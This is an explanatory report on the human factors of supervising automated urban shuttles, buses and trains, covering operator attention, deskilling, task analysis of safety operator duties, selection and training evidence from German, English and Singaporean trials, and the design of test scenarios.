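# Human Factors of Supervising Automated Shuttles and Semi-Automated Urban Transport: Attention, Driving Skill and Response to Failures

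## Who supervises automated urban transport, and why supervision is difficult

Automated urban transport means passenger vehicles that run in towns and cities with a computer doing most or all of the driving. It includes small shuttles on campuses, full-size buses, and metro trains, some of which have run automatically for decades. In all of these services, someone on board or in a control room still watches the vehicle, and someone has to act when the automation cannot handle a situation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines and procedures, ask whether people can do this work as required.

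Low-speed shuttles typically carry around a dozen people over a short fixed route, such as between a railway station and a hospital. The European research project CityMobil was already studying them in the 2000s. Automated buses are larger and follow ordinary bus routes in mixed traffic. Metro and light rail trains run on track that other traffic cannot enter, or can enter only at a few points. Automatic train operation (ATO), the system that accelerates, brakes and stops these trains, has been in use for much longer than automated driving on the road.

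On a shuttle or bus, the responsible person is usually a safety operator, a trained member of staff who rides on board, monitors the vehicle and can stop it or drive it manually. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), operators in Singapore rejected the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". Their duties included giving feedback on the vehicle's performance and learning to drive with the steering wheel on the left, rather than on the right as is normal in Singapore.

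A remote supervisor watches from a control room, sometimes overseeing several vehicles at once. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* distinguishes remote assistance, in which the supervisor sends information or advice so that the vehicle can continue by itself, from remote driving, in which the supervisor takes over the braking, steering and acceleration. Metro trains may have a driver in the cab, an attendant among the passengers, or no staff at all. When an unstaffed vehicle stops, only the passengers are at the scene, and what they understand and do affects how safely the incident ends.

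### Levels and grades of automation

How much a supervisor has to do depends on how tasks are divided between person and machine. Road and rail engineers use separate scales to describe this division.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for road vehicles, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation without restrictions on where or when it works). At Level 2 the automation steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, notices what the automation misses and takes over immediately when necessary. At Level 3 the automation performs the whole driving task, and the person may look away but must respond to a request from the system. At Level 4 the automation also performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, without human help if something breaks or the vehicle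 is about to leave the conditions for which it is suitable. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include the type of road, weather, light and geographical area.

*The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, summarises the Grades of Automation (GoA) that railways use. At GoA1, a driver controls the train while automatic protection checks that it keeps to the speed limits. At GoA2, automatic train operation (ATO) controls the speed and the driver stays in the cab to watch the instruments and the track. GoA3 has no driver in the cab, only an attendant on the train who checks that the doors have closed. GoA4 needs no staff on board.

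| Level or grade | Who must be ready to act | Urban example |
|---|---|---|
| SAE Level 2 | A driver who supervises constantly | A city bus that steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches the road |
| SAE Level 3 | A driver who may look away but must respond to a request | A bus that drives itself on a separate busway and alerts the driver before the busway ends |
| SAE Level 4 | Nobody on board, by design | A shuttle on a fixed route around a campus |
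| GoA2 | A train driver in the cab | Victoria line, London |
| GoA3 | An attendant on the train | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA4 | Control-room staff | Line 14, Paris |

An SAE level reflects what a system's designers intend, regardless of how people use it. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver and is neglecting that role. The level also means little without the operational design domain. People movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep everything else off the route. A Level 3 system on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather has a harder technical task despite its lower level.

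Many Level 4 vehicles in current trials carry a safety operator, although by SAE's definitions anyone riding in one is a passenger who need not supervise it or respond to a failure. The operator is there because the company or the authorities do not yet want to rely on the design alone. Until they do, the work resembles Level 2 driving, because the operator must watch constantly and act immediately when the automation gets something wrong. Findings about Level 2 drivers may therefore apply to these operators better than the Level 4 label suggests.

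Some evidence from rail suggests that the middle of the automation scale is hardest for staff. The European Union Agency for Railways reports first results in which staff had a more balanced workload and less fatigue at GoA3 and GoA4 than at GoA2. In the arrangement the agency favours, remote staff step in only when the automation detects its own limits and requests help. These results come from main-line rail, and the diagram shows the direction of the effects but not exact scores, so the size of any benefit on a metro is unknown.

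### Where services run in late 2026

There appears to be no worldwide count of automated shuttle and bus services, or of how many have a safety operator. Reports from individual cities describe services both with and without one. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reports that the Norwegian road authority cleared a Karsan bus in Stavanger to run without a safety operator after a little over three years of service on the same route, and calls this a first for Europe. *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* (Borrás, September 2026) reports that two Level 4 shuttles operate at the airport with no human monitor.

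Singapore is trialling two shuttle services in the district of Punggol, one from Grab and WeRide and the other from ComfortDelGro and Pony.ai. *Punggol's second autonomous shuttle draws hundreds of bookings on launch day* (Anand, 2026) described the ComfortDelGro service as driverless when it opened in June on a three-stop route. The shuttles may still have had safety operators, since a CNA article about such operators three months later also concerned Punggol. On 5 November a Grab shuttle failed to give way to a woman and a child at a crossing, according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026). There had been two near misses by 9 November, and CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) described residents as worried but open to the trials continuing.

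Robotaxi services also often keep a person aboard. London's first service must do so because its cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally require a human. As of September, no company had yet used the separate permit route for driverless services (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Bolt's five Level 4 cars in Luxembourg each carry a safety operator and are not yet open to the public (Browning, 2026, *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg*).

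### What can go wrong for a supervisor

A supervisor has to maintain situation awareness. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) draws on Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a safety operator whose shuttle is approaching a parked delivery van might see the open rear door, realise that someone is unloading, and expect that person to step into the road and the shuttle to brake hard with people standing inside.

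Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task relative to what the person can supply, and both too much and too little cause problems. An operator on a nearly empty loop in mid-morning may have nothing to do for an hour. If the shuttle then stops in a junction, the operator suddenly faces an alarm, questions from passengers and a driver honking behind. Such work has been described as "99% boredom and 1% sudden terror", a phrase that *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces to 1975.

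A supervisor who no longer follows the vehicle's situation closely enough to act in time is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues, a working group from universities, research institutes and vehicle makers, distinguish this from two other states. A driver in the loop has physical control and monitors the situation, while a supervisor on the loop monitors without physical control. They count anyone who has stopped monitoring as out of the loop, including a person who is steering by hand while thinking about something else. They treat these states as a matter of degree. In these terms, a safety operator has to stay on the loop for a whole shift. An operator who has been answering one passenger's questions for the past two stops is probably no longer on the loop.

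Over-reliance means trusting the automation more than its reliability justifies, and so checking it too little. After a shuttle has stopped correctly for pedestrians several thousand times, its operator may no longer reach towards the stop button as the shuttle approaches a crossing. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) summarises an experiment with an automated car in which 28% of participants crashed in a staged conflict, mainly because they trusted the car.

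It is harder to establish how common over-reliance is in practice. According to a figure cited by Papadimitriou and colleagues, 77% of incidents in NASA's aviation reporting database involve over-reliance. They also cite a study of 143 incidents from the same database in which it accounted for 2.77% of situation awareness errors. The two figures count different things, and neither is a safe guide to shuttles. In a ship simulator, researchers found no correlation between officer cadets' trust in the autopilot and how long they took to recognise its failure.

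Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about whether the automation or the person is in control, or about what the automation will do. Suppose an operator drives a shuttle by hand around roadworks and then lets go of the controls, thinking automatic mode is back on. If the shuttle is still in manual mode, neither the operator nor the automation is driving. De Winter and colleagues note that such errors are more likely when a system has many modes and can switch between them by itself.

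Behavioural adaptation occurs when people respond to a system by changing their behaviour in ways its designers did not intend. When ships acquired radar in the mid-twentieth century, crews sailed faster, which offset part of the safety gain. The people who adapt to a shuttle may well be outside it. For example, cyclists who learn that it always brakes may start cutting across its path, causing more sudden stops for passengers.

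None of these problems is inevitable. De Winter and colleagues report that automated driving improved situation awareness in some experiments, probably because drivers who had a reason to stay attentive could use the effort they saved on steering to look around. Merat and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the common claim that more automation leaves drivers less able to intervene still lacked concrete evidence.

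*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a later simulator study in which participants drove twice in a simulated private car whose automation failed without warning. In one drive they only had to read message signs along the road, while in the other they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the search task, they took longer to regain control after the failure and left their lane more often. Both drives had the same kind of automation failure, so the difference probably came from what the drivers were doing beforehand. A safety operator using a tablet to view passenger information is in a similar position to the drivers doing the search task.

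### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which predates all of these road services, examines why such problems accompany automation so persistently. It is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, but its reasoning applies to transport with little change.

The difficulty of supervision begins with how the job is designed. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge called the result an arbitrary collection of tasks. On a shuttle, these might include getting past an illegally parked car, obeying a police officer's hand signals and deciding whether a collapsed passenger needs an ambulance.

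Apart from these leftover tasks, the person has to monitor the automation and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how much to do and when. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After monitoring for long enough, the experienced operator may become a beginner again, and find it hard to tell whether a poor response from the plant means a fault or a misjudged action. A bus operator who brakes by hand for the first time in weeks and feels the vehicle lurch has the same doubt. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, and unusual conditions demand more skill than normal ones.

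Besides manual skill, the operator needs to be able to work out what has happened. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They therefore retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A transport company that recruits its first safety operators from its bus drivers could face the same problem ten years later.

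The operator also needs to keep track of what the process is doing and is about to do. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so that they could build up this knowledge. A supervisor who must act within seconds does not have that time and has to decide with very little information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was close to impossible for a person, even though it looks easier than taking over. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A city street offers more to look at, so for shuttles the half-hour figure is a warning rather than a rule for shift lengths. An alarm can do the watching, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and people do not closely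 watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation thus gives the supervisor a task that only someone in active control can do. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training, which would be costly for a transport company. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony as a solution that worsens the problem it was supposed to reduce, and extend the term beyond automation to training and procedures. Bainbridge had already noticed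 one such irony in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

How strongly the argument applies to a particular service depends largely on whether the vehicle can simply stop. Bainbridge accepted that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, but a shuttle usually can, using a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping helps less when the vehicle comes to rest on a tramway or a train halts in a tunnel, and it does not help at all when the automation has failed to detect the problem. Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response can deal with failures that develop within a few seconds, and that without one, nobody should build the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A shuttle that does not give way at a crossing is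 close to this case, because an operator who expects it to stop discovers the error only when it fails to slow down, which leaves very little time to respond.

### Six pitfalls

Later research has added to Bainbridge's account, and de Winter and colleagues sort the literature into six pitfalls:

1. loss of situation awareness and mode awareness
2. deskilling
3. unbalanced mental workload
4. behavioural adaptation
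5. misuse, which includes over-reliance
6. disuse

Deskilling is the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described. Little experimental evidence has been found for this pitfall, because a proper test would have to follow one group that stopped using the automation for a long period and another that kept using it.

Disuse means failing to use automation where it would help. False alarms are a frequent cause, and designers cannot remove them entirely because a warning strict enough to avoid them may come too late. A safety operator whose shuttle keeps braking for wet leaves may decide to drive that stretch by hand. This keeps the operator in practice, but the service loses any safety benefit the automation offered there. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

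Abbink and two co-authors disagree about what causes the problems they list. Abbink blames traded control, in which the person and the computer take turns driving. He recommends shared control, in which both act on the steering wheel at once and the driver feels the automation's guidance as a force. A co-author replies that traded control is the more promising way to improve road safety. They agree on shared control for surroundings of medium complexity and traded control for simple ones. Both sides were considering private cars, and many low-speed shuttles have no steering wheel through which to share control.

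The same gap affects most of the evidence on supervision. Papadimitriou and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of trust, situation awareness, takeover and training in automated transport, of which 41 concerned roads, 21 aviation, 9 shipping and only 3 rail. The road studies of trust took place mostly in driving simulators. Compared with a volunteer who spends an hour in a simulated car, an employee who has ridden the same shuttle loop every working day for months has more training and knows the route better, but has also had far longer to get used to uneventful trips.

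## Defining the safety operator's job and choosing people for it

A company that plans to run an automated shuttle has to define the safety operator's job before hiring anyone. The job may outlast the trials. Singapore's Land Transport Authority said in *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* that safety operators would stay on board even once the service was fully open to the public. ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026) lists duties that include monitoring, manual driving, checking the vehicle before and after each run, and recording anything unusual. A recruiter would also need to know what operators must be able to see, reach and decide, and how quickly.

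### Analysing the job task by task

A task analysis supplies this detail. The analyst rides along on ordinary shifts, asks operators to talk through their work, reads the incident logs and breaks the job into tasks. For each task, the analyst records the information the operator needs, the control they use, the time available and what happens if they miss the task. The table shows how five entries might look for a low-speed shuttle. The times are illustrative, and a company would have to measure them on its own route.

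| Task | Information needed | Control | Time available | If the operator misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a hazard that the shuttle has not detected | Where other road users are heading, and whether the shuttle is slowing as it usually does | Stop button or brake | One or two seconds | Collision |
| Confirm that the way is clear at a junction | Traffic from every direction, and the time the shuttle needs to cross | Clearance button | No deadline, but the check is out of date within seconds | Collision, hard braking or a blocked road |
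| Drive round a badly parked car | Width of the gap, oncoming traffic, position of the programmed path | Joystick or handheld controller | A minute or more, with traffic waiting | Scraped vehicle or a long delay |
| Check that passengers are seated and belted | A view of the whole cabin | Voice | Before departure | Injuries when the shuttle brakes |
| Inspect the sensors and brakes | Checklist and fault messages | Cleaning cloth, brake test | Before the first run | A fault appears with passengers on board |

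The written procedure is a poor basis for such a list, because operators change the job as they learn it. *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* (Schuß, Rollwagen and Riener, 2022) describes operators who looked into a junction ahead of a planned stop and switched to manual mode to keep the shuttle moving. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) reports interviews with the operators of an automated minibus near Didcot in England. Their instructions were to take over whenever they had doubts about safety, but they also took over to keep passengers comfortable where they expected the bus to brake hard, and to avoid holding up the drivers behind in heavy traffic.

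### A worked example: clearing a junction

Some shuttles stop at junctions where they must give way, then wait for the operator to confirm that the road is clear. Giving this clearance was a typical task on the RealLabHH service, which ran EasyMile shuttles in the Bergedorf district of Hamburg in 2020 and 2021. The operator stood in the cabin with a joystick panel hanging from their neck and gave clearance on a touchscreen to the right, next to the door (Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl, 2024, *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*).

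The task has five steps:

1. Recognise why the shuttle has stopped. A planned stop needs clearance, whereas a stop for an obstacle may need manual driving.
2. Check that the passengers are ready for the shuttle to move.
3. Look left, right and along any cycle path or pedestrian crossing on the shuttle's route, and judge whether the gap in traffic is long enough.
4. Press the clearance button.
5. Look again, and watch the shuttle cross with a hand near the stop button.

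The shuttle is stationary, so the operator can take as long as necessary over the first three steps. Time becomes critical between the operator's last look at the traffic and the moment the shuttle is clear of the road. Suppose the shuttle must travel 12 metres to get clear and accelerates at 0.8 metres per second squared. It needs √(2 × 12 ÷ 0.8), or about 5.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 76 metres in that time. If turning to the screen and finding the button adds two seconds, the car covers 104 metres. If the button is in the operator's line of sight, the delay might be only half a second, and the car covers 83 metres. An operator who can see 90 metres along the road could therefore clear the junction safely with the button in the line of sight, but not with the button on the screen.

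The direction of the turn also matters. Germany drives on the right, so the nearest lane of cars comes from the left, while the screen by the door is on the right. Schrank and colleagues recommend placing a clearance button on the side the operator has to check.

If an operator clears the junction too early, the shuttle's own obstacle detection is the only protection, and even if it works, the passengers experience hard braking. Waiting too long creates a queue, and impatient drivers may overtake. An operator who has found the road empty on the last fifty trips may also press the button out of habit as soon as the shuttle stops, without looking, and a log of button presses would not show this.

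The analysis should also cover the order of actions. On the Didcot minibus, operators had to press override icons on a screen at crossings and junctions, and pressing them in the wrong order could make the bus brake hard. The developer corrected this after an operator explained it.

### What operators do on the road

Schuß and colleagues interviewed five operators from two German shuttle services, in Kelheim and Kronach. Two were chief operators, interviewed for about 90 minutes each. The researchers accompanied the other three on their shifts for 12 hours in total. They sorted their findings into six roles.

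Three of the roles concern the vehicle and the street. As traffic controllers, the operators waved other drivers past, because many would not overtake the slow shuttle without a human signal. They also asked people not to park in its way. As technicians, they cleaned sensors, removed small obstacles and reported faults they could not fix. As "drivers", they watched the surroundings through windows and mirrors, and used a joystick to return the shuttle to its exact path after a stop. The companies running the services said the shuttles were in manual mode about half the time.

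The remaining roles concern passengers. The "psychologist" reassured nervous people, in one case by joking that it was the operator's first ride too. The informant explained why the shuttle had stopped and how it worked. The supervisor oversaw the passengers, telling them to fasten their seat belts and not to eat or drink.

Five operators at two sites are too few to show how common each role is elsewhere. Schrank and colleagues compared RealLabHH with two other services, HEAT in a new district of central Hamburg and TaBuLa in the old town of Lauenburg, and found that the work can differ greatly even between services in the same region. The researchers first observed 32 rides.

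| | HEAT | RealLabHH | TaBuLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical interventions | Driving round parked vehicles, clearing lane changes | Clearing junctions, clearing the shuttle to continue after abrupt braking | Driving manually to let oncoming traffic pass or get round parked vehicles |
| Rides observed | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Manual interventions per hour | 6.4 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| Time in manual mode | 17.8% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
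| Events that were time-critical | 10.0% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
| Mental effort, from 0 to 150 | 79 | 55 | 55 |

The HEAT operators intervened least often but reported the most effort. Their interventions lasted roughly 100 seconds on average, compared with less than 8 seconds at RealLabHH, based on dividing the time in manual mode by the number of interventions. At RealLabHH, an intervention was often just a clearance. HEAT's shuttles were also the fastest, at up to 25 km/h, and ran among many pedestrians and cyclists. A company that used the number of interventions to estimate workload would have ranked these services wrongly.

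In October 2021, the researchers interviewed three operators from each service. All three projects had added an operator's workplace to a vehicle whose designers had not planned for one. Of the operators' 41 comments on ergonomics, 40 were negative. Operators had no seat from which they could both watch the traffic and reach the controls. One at RealLabHH compared the constant turning between screens to ballet, and one at TaBuLa often hit the emergency call button by accident with an elbow or shoulder.

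TaBuLa's operators nevertheless gave almost all their controls top marks. They rated the system's transparency (how clear its state and decisions were to them) at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.7 at HEAT and 2.3 at RealLabHH. They had been in the job for an average of 29 months, compared with eight at HEAT and six at RealLabHH, so their experience, as well as the interface, may explain the difference.

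Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University found similar physical problems in the United States. For *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations* (Fox and Martelaro, 2025), they observed one company's shuttles in several cities and interviewed operators, attendants and support staff. They then did a physical task analysis (movements and postures) and a cognitive one (what the person has to notice and decide). Their data included video, eye tracking and system logs. The project also covered the company's control room and tests of collision warnings on Canadian buses.

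The seats on board lacked cushioning and lower-back support, and attendants had to keep turning to see around the vehicle. The display was at an awkward height, so they often had to raise their arms to use it, which made them less accurate and increased the strain over time. At one site with complex traffic, attendants had to intervene manually so often that their mental workload stayed high, and they described the work as mentally and physically tiring. Fox and Martelaro do not state how many attendants took part or how often they intervened, so although their findings are a useful checklist for a new vehicle, they don't establish how common the problems are.

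### Hosting passengers while watching the road

Some passenger care is needed for safety or access, so it cannot all be dropped to reduce the operator's workload. The shuttles in Kelheim and Kronach often braked abruptly, so someone had to make sure that passengers wore their belts. TRL's *Driver Duties in Automated Passenger Services* lists deploying ramps and giving information among drivers' non-driving duties. If the operator no longer deploys the ramp, wheelchair users who need it cannot board unless another person or a device does so.

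These duties often compete with watching the road when the operator's attention is most needed. Schuß and colleagues saw passengers turn to the operator for an explanation when the shuttle stopped unexpectedly, which is also when the operator has to find the cause, check the traffic and decide how to continue. In a separate online questionnaire with 40 respondents, 55% saw informing passengers as the operator's central role, and nobody mentioned surveillance. Passengers who see the role this way have little reason to wait until the next stop to ask a question.

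One solution is to add a second member of staff. An operator at HEAT said that they usually worked in pairs, with one person looking after the passengers while the other drove. The Didcot minibus also began with two operators, who took turns in the driving seat. Later, most of them felt ready to work alone, and the bus company let them choose. Using one operator makes sense for staffing costs, but feeling ready is weak evidence that one person can do both jobs. None of these studies measured whether operators missed more while talking to passengers. The simulator drivers described earlier recovered control more slowly after a visual search task, which is some reason for caution about combining the jobs.

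A cheaper approach is to do most of the hosting while the shuttle is stationary. In Kelheim and Kronach, the shuttles usually waited 15 minutes at the final stops, long enough for the operator to explain the belts and the sudden stops. The Didcot service added an electronic sign that told passengers when the bus was driving itself, so fewer of them may have needed to ask the operator. A company could also ban conversation with the operator while the vehicle is moving, and test the rule before the public launch. According to Mothership (2026), Grab's early rides for invited residents in Punggol were partly meant to refine how operators deal with passengers.

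### What the job requires of a person

Once the tasks are clear, a company can ask what kind of person would do them well. Researchers at the University of the West of England reviewed the evidence on this before the Didcot trial. *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses* (Calvert, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) separates aptitudes that bus drivers already need from those that conventional driving doesn't require. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how well the evidence supports choosing safety operators by each aptitude.

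| Aptitude | Shared with bus driving? | Main evidence | Strength for choosing operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth driving and friendly service | Yes | Research on the quality of conventional bus services | Moderate, since operators do some of the same work |
| Conscientiousness and coping with stress | Yes | Research on selecting bus drivers and on their wellbeing | Moderate |
| No extreme tendency to seek sensation or become bored | Yes | Indian bus drivers with very high or very low scores had more crashes | Weak, a correlation in conventional driving |
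| Concentration | Yes, but operators mostly monitor | Vigilance tasks in which performance fell within 15 minutes | Strong that the task is hard, weak on who will cope |
| Resistance to fatigue | Yes, but the type of fatigue may differ | A survey of London bus drivers and a driving simulator experiment | Moderate |
| Rapid return to manual control | No | Simulator studies, many with members of the public | Moderate that people find it hard, weak on who does it well |
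| Keeping up driving skills that are rarely used | No | Concerns among airline pilots | Weak |
| Confidence in switching modes | No | Cautious driving for up to 55 seconds after a takeover | Weak |
| Accurate understanding of the automation and appropriate trust in it | No | Aviation and simulator research | Moderate as a training goal, weak as a hiring test |

Calvert and colleagues found little research on people who drive automated buses, and none of the studies they reviewed compared applicants' test scores with how well those applicants later supervised a vehicle. The table is therefore more useful for deciding what to train and observe than for rejecting applicants.

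Calvert and colleagues doubted that the best bus drivers would also be the best safety operators, but did not consider the question settled. Their discussion of fatigue gives a reason for this doubt. Continuous steering and braking cause active fatigue, while monitoring with little to do causes passive fatigue. In the simulator experiment they cite, 30 minutes was enough to change participants' state, and passive fatigue was the kind that impaired their braking and steering in an emergency. Someone who copes well with a crowded city route could therefore still struggle on a quiet loop.

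They suggest borrowing tests used to select train drivers. One measures how well a person responds to rare signals over a long period, which resembles monitoring a shuttle. Others cover divided attention, learning rules and coordinating both hands, the last of which may be relevant to using a joystick. The tests would still need to be checked against how well shuttle operators perform.

### Selection and training in practice

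The Didcot trial used none of these psychological tests. First Bus advertised the role at one of its depots and considered applicants' driving experience, their collisions in the previous five years, complaints from the public and their attitude to the trial. It chose six drivers with 4 to 16 years of experience. Their training took less than two days. They tried the bus on an off-road track, spent a morning in the classroom, then practised on the route. There was no formal test, but each driver had to complete at least two laps in the driving seat.

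Flower and colleagues interviewed all six operators during each of two services in 2023, and also interviewed their trainer. None of the operators reported difficulty concentrating. One found his first takeover slightly difficult and felt some fear at the same junction on the next lap, but by the end of the trial none had concerns about taking control. Neither service had a safety incident or near miss. The researchers concluded that selection and training had been simpler than the literature suggested. They acknowledged that they had not objectively measured attention or takeover time, and that the operators were proud to be involved.

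On the trial's first service, a 12-minute loop, three operators said they took over two to four times per lap, not counting places where manual driving was always necessary. With a departure every 15 minutes, that is 8 to 16 times an hour, and they swapped seats every hour or two. More reliable automation and longer solo shifts would leave operators with much less to keep them alert. Calvert and colleagues worried most about that situation, but the trial did not test it.

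Operators' trust in the bus also changed too quickly to be a good hiring criterion. At first, some were frightened and took over "for every small reason", but after a few weeks they were letting the bus correct itself when it came close to the kerb. An applicant who seems too wary on the first day may trust the bus too much three months later, so a company would learn more by checking trust repeatedly after hiring. The operators also disagreed about who was responsible in automated mode. Some thought they were entirely responsible, while one thought the system shared the responsibility. The trainer said the operators were legally responsible, and a job description should make this clear.

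The training was probably short partly because the Didcot bus had a steering wheel and pedals, so the operators could take over with movements they had practised for years. In Darwin CAV's *What's it like to operate an autonomous passenger vehicle?*, two former bus drivers say that operating a shuttle without a steering wheel felt strange at first and that they had to learn to use a handheld controller. One operator in the German comparison needed three months to learn the system.

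Flower and colleagues suggest that people without bus experience might need stricter selection and additional training. The Straits Times' *Wanted* (2025) reports that Grab was training more than ten of its former drivers as safety operators for Punggol, including one who had driven private-hire cars for nine years. Familiarity with the particular vehicle also matters. After an accident involving a Punggol shuttle, the acting minister wrote in *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (Singapore Ministry of Transport, 2026) that the familiarisation phase was important for safety officers to get used to how the vehicles behave.

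A company can use its task analysis to set recruits a more demanding test than two uneventful laps. Those laps would show that a recruit can operate the controls, but little about how they would handle a cyclist the shuttle has not detected. For the junction task, an assessor could ask the recruit to give clearance in light and heavy traffic while a passenger asks questions, and record where the recruit looks before pressing the button.

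## Building scenarios that show problems before passengers ride

To learn how its safety operators would handle a cyclist the shuttle has not detected, a company has to stage the event rather than wait for it to happen in service. The result will depend on details such as how far away the cyclist is and whether the operator could have seen them coming. A test scenario is a written description that fixes these details, so that every operator faces the same problem and another team can repeat the test.

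### Writing a scenario

A scenario needs six entries. The table shows how they might look for the cyclist, with illustrative distances and times.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The automation's limit | The shuttle does not detect a cyclist partly behind a parked van |
| Triggering event | The cyclist pulls out when the shuttle is 20 metres away and travelling at 18 km/h |
| Cues visible beforehand | The cyclist's head shows above the bonnet for three seconds, and the shuttle does not slow as it usually does |
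| Time available | 2.5 seconds from the trigger |
| Correct response | Press the stop button, then check the passengers |
| Measure of success | The operator presses the button in time, and leaves it alone in matching runs where the cyclist waits |

At 18 km/h, the shuttle covers 5 metres per second and would reach the cyclist, 20 metres away, in 4 seconds. If it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres to stop, so braking has to begin within the first 15 metres, which take 3 seconds. If the brakes need half a second to respond, the operator has 2.5 seconds to press the button. At 25 km/h, the same calculation leaves about one second.

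An automated shuttle can warn its operator only about problems it detects. It can sound an alarm when it detects a fault in its own sensor, but not when it misses a cyclist. A company that tests only failures that trigger an alarm will not find out whether its operators are watching the road.

The cues make it possible to distinguish anticipation from reaction. An operator who spots the cyclist's head has 5.5 seconds instead of 2.5, and may already have a hand on the button. Without cues, even an excellent supervisor can only react. The matching runs prevent an operator who stops at every parked van from getting a perfect score.

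### Choosing what to test

A company can look for scenarios on paper before it has a vehicle. Rämä and Koskinen (2019), in *Exploring Driver and Operator Behaviour Models in the Context of Automated Driving*, divided urban driving in a private car into six subtasks, such as parking and driving through intersections. They crossed these with 12 sets of circumstances, including cyclists, darkness and sudden incidents, and considered each combination using three theories of behaviour, which made a grid of 216 cells. This grid and a similar one for highways produced a list of 20 human issues. A shuttle company could use the tasks from its own task analysis as the rows and could probably dismiss most of the cells quickly.

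DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, uses a similar method for complete transport systems. Its *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022) builds scenarios by combining the type of road, the vehicle's initial manoeuvre, a traffic hazard, a malfunction and the visibility, to avoid overlooking rare but severe cases. The scenarios leave out fires, conflicts between passengers, boarding and alighting, minimal risk manoeuvres after a loss of function, and remote intervention. A company has to write those scenarios itself, and they cover much of the work its staff are there to do.

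*Testing Scenarios for Human Factors Research in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Gold, Naujoks and colleagues, 2017) reviews the scenarios researchers had used for Level 3 cars and classifies them by urgency, predictability, criticality and the complexity of the driver's response. The cyclist scenario is urgent and critical but needs only a simple response, while driving round a badly parked car is neither urgent nor critical but needs a complex one. Researchers who tested only emergency stops would learn little about how operators cope with the parked car.

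Standards and regulations do not fill this gap. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and the human-machine interface. In 2025, ISO added a standard on turning written scenarios into test cases for a simulator, track or road. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A companion proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world testing. According to meeting records from GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Companies therefore have to set their own pass marks for operators.

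### Simulator, track, hidden driver or live service

| Setting | What a company can learn there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | How operators respond to dangerous failures, with the same timing for everyone | Traffic follows a script, and nobody is in real danger |
| Test track | How operators use the real controls and brakes | Operators expect something to happen, and the surroundings are simple |
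| Hidden driver ("Wizard of Oz") | How people supervise apparent automation in real traffic | The hidden driver's timing varies, and dangerous failures are off limits |
| Live service | How operators behave over months with real passengers | Serious failures are rare, and nobody can safely stage them |

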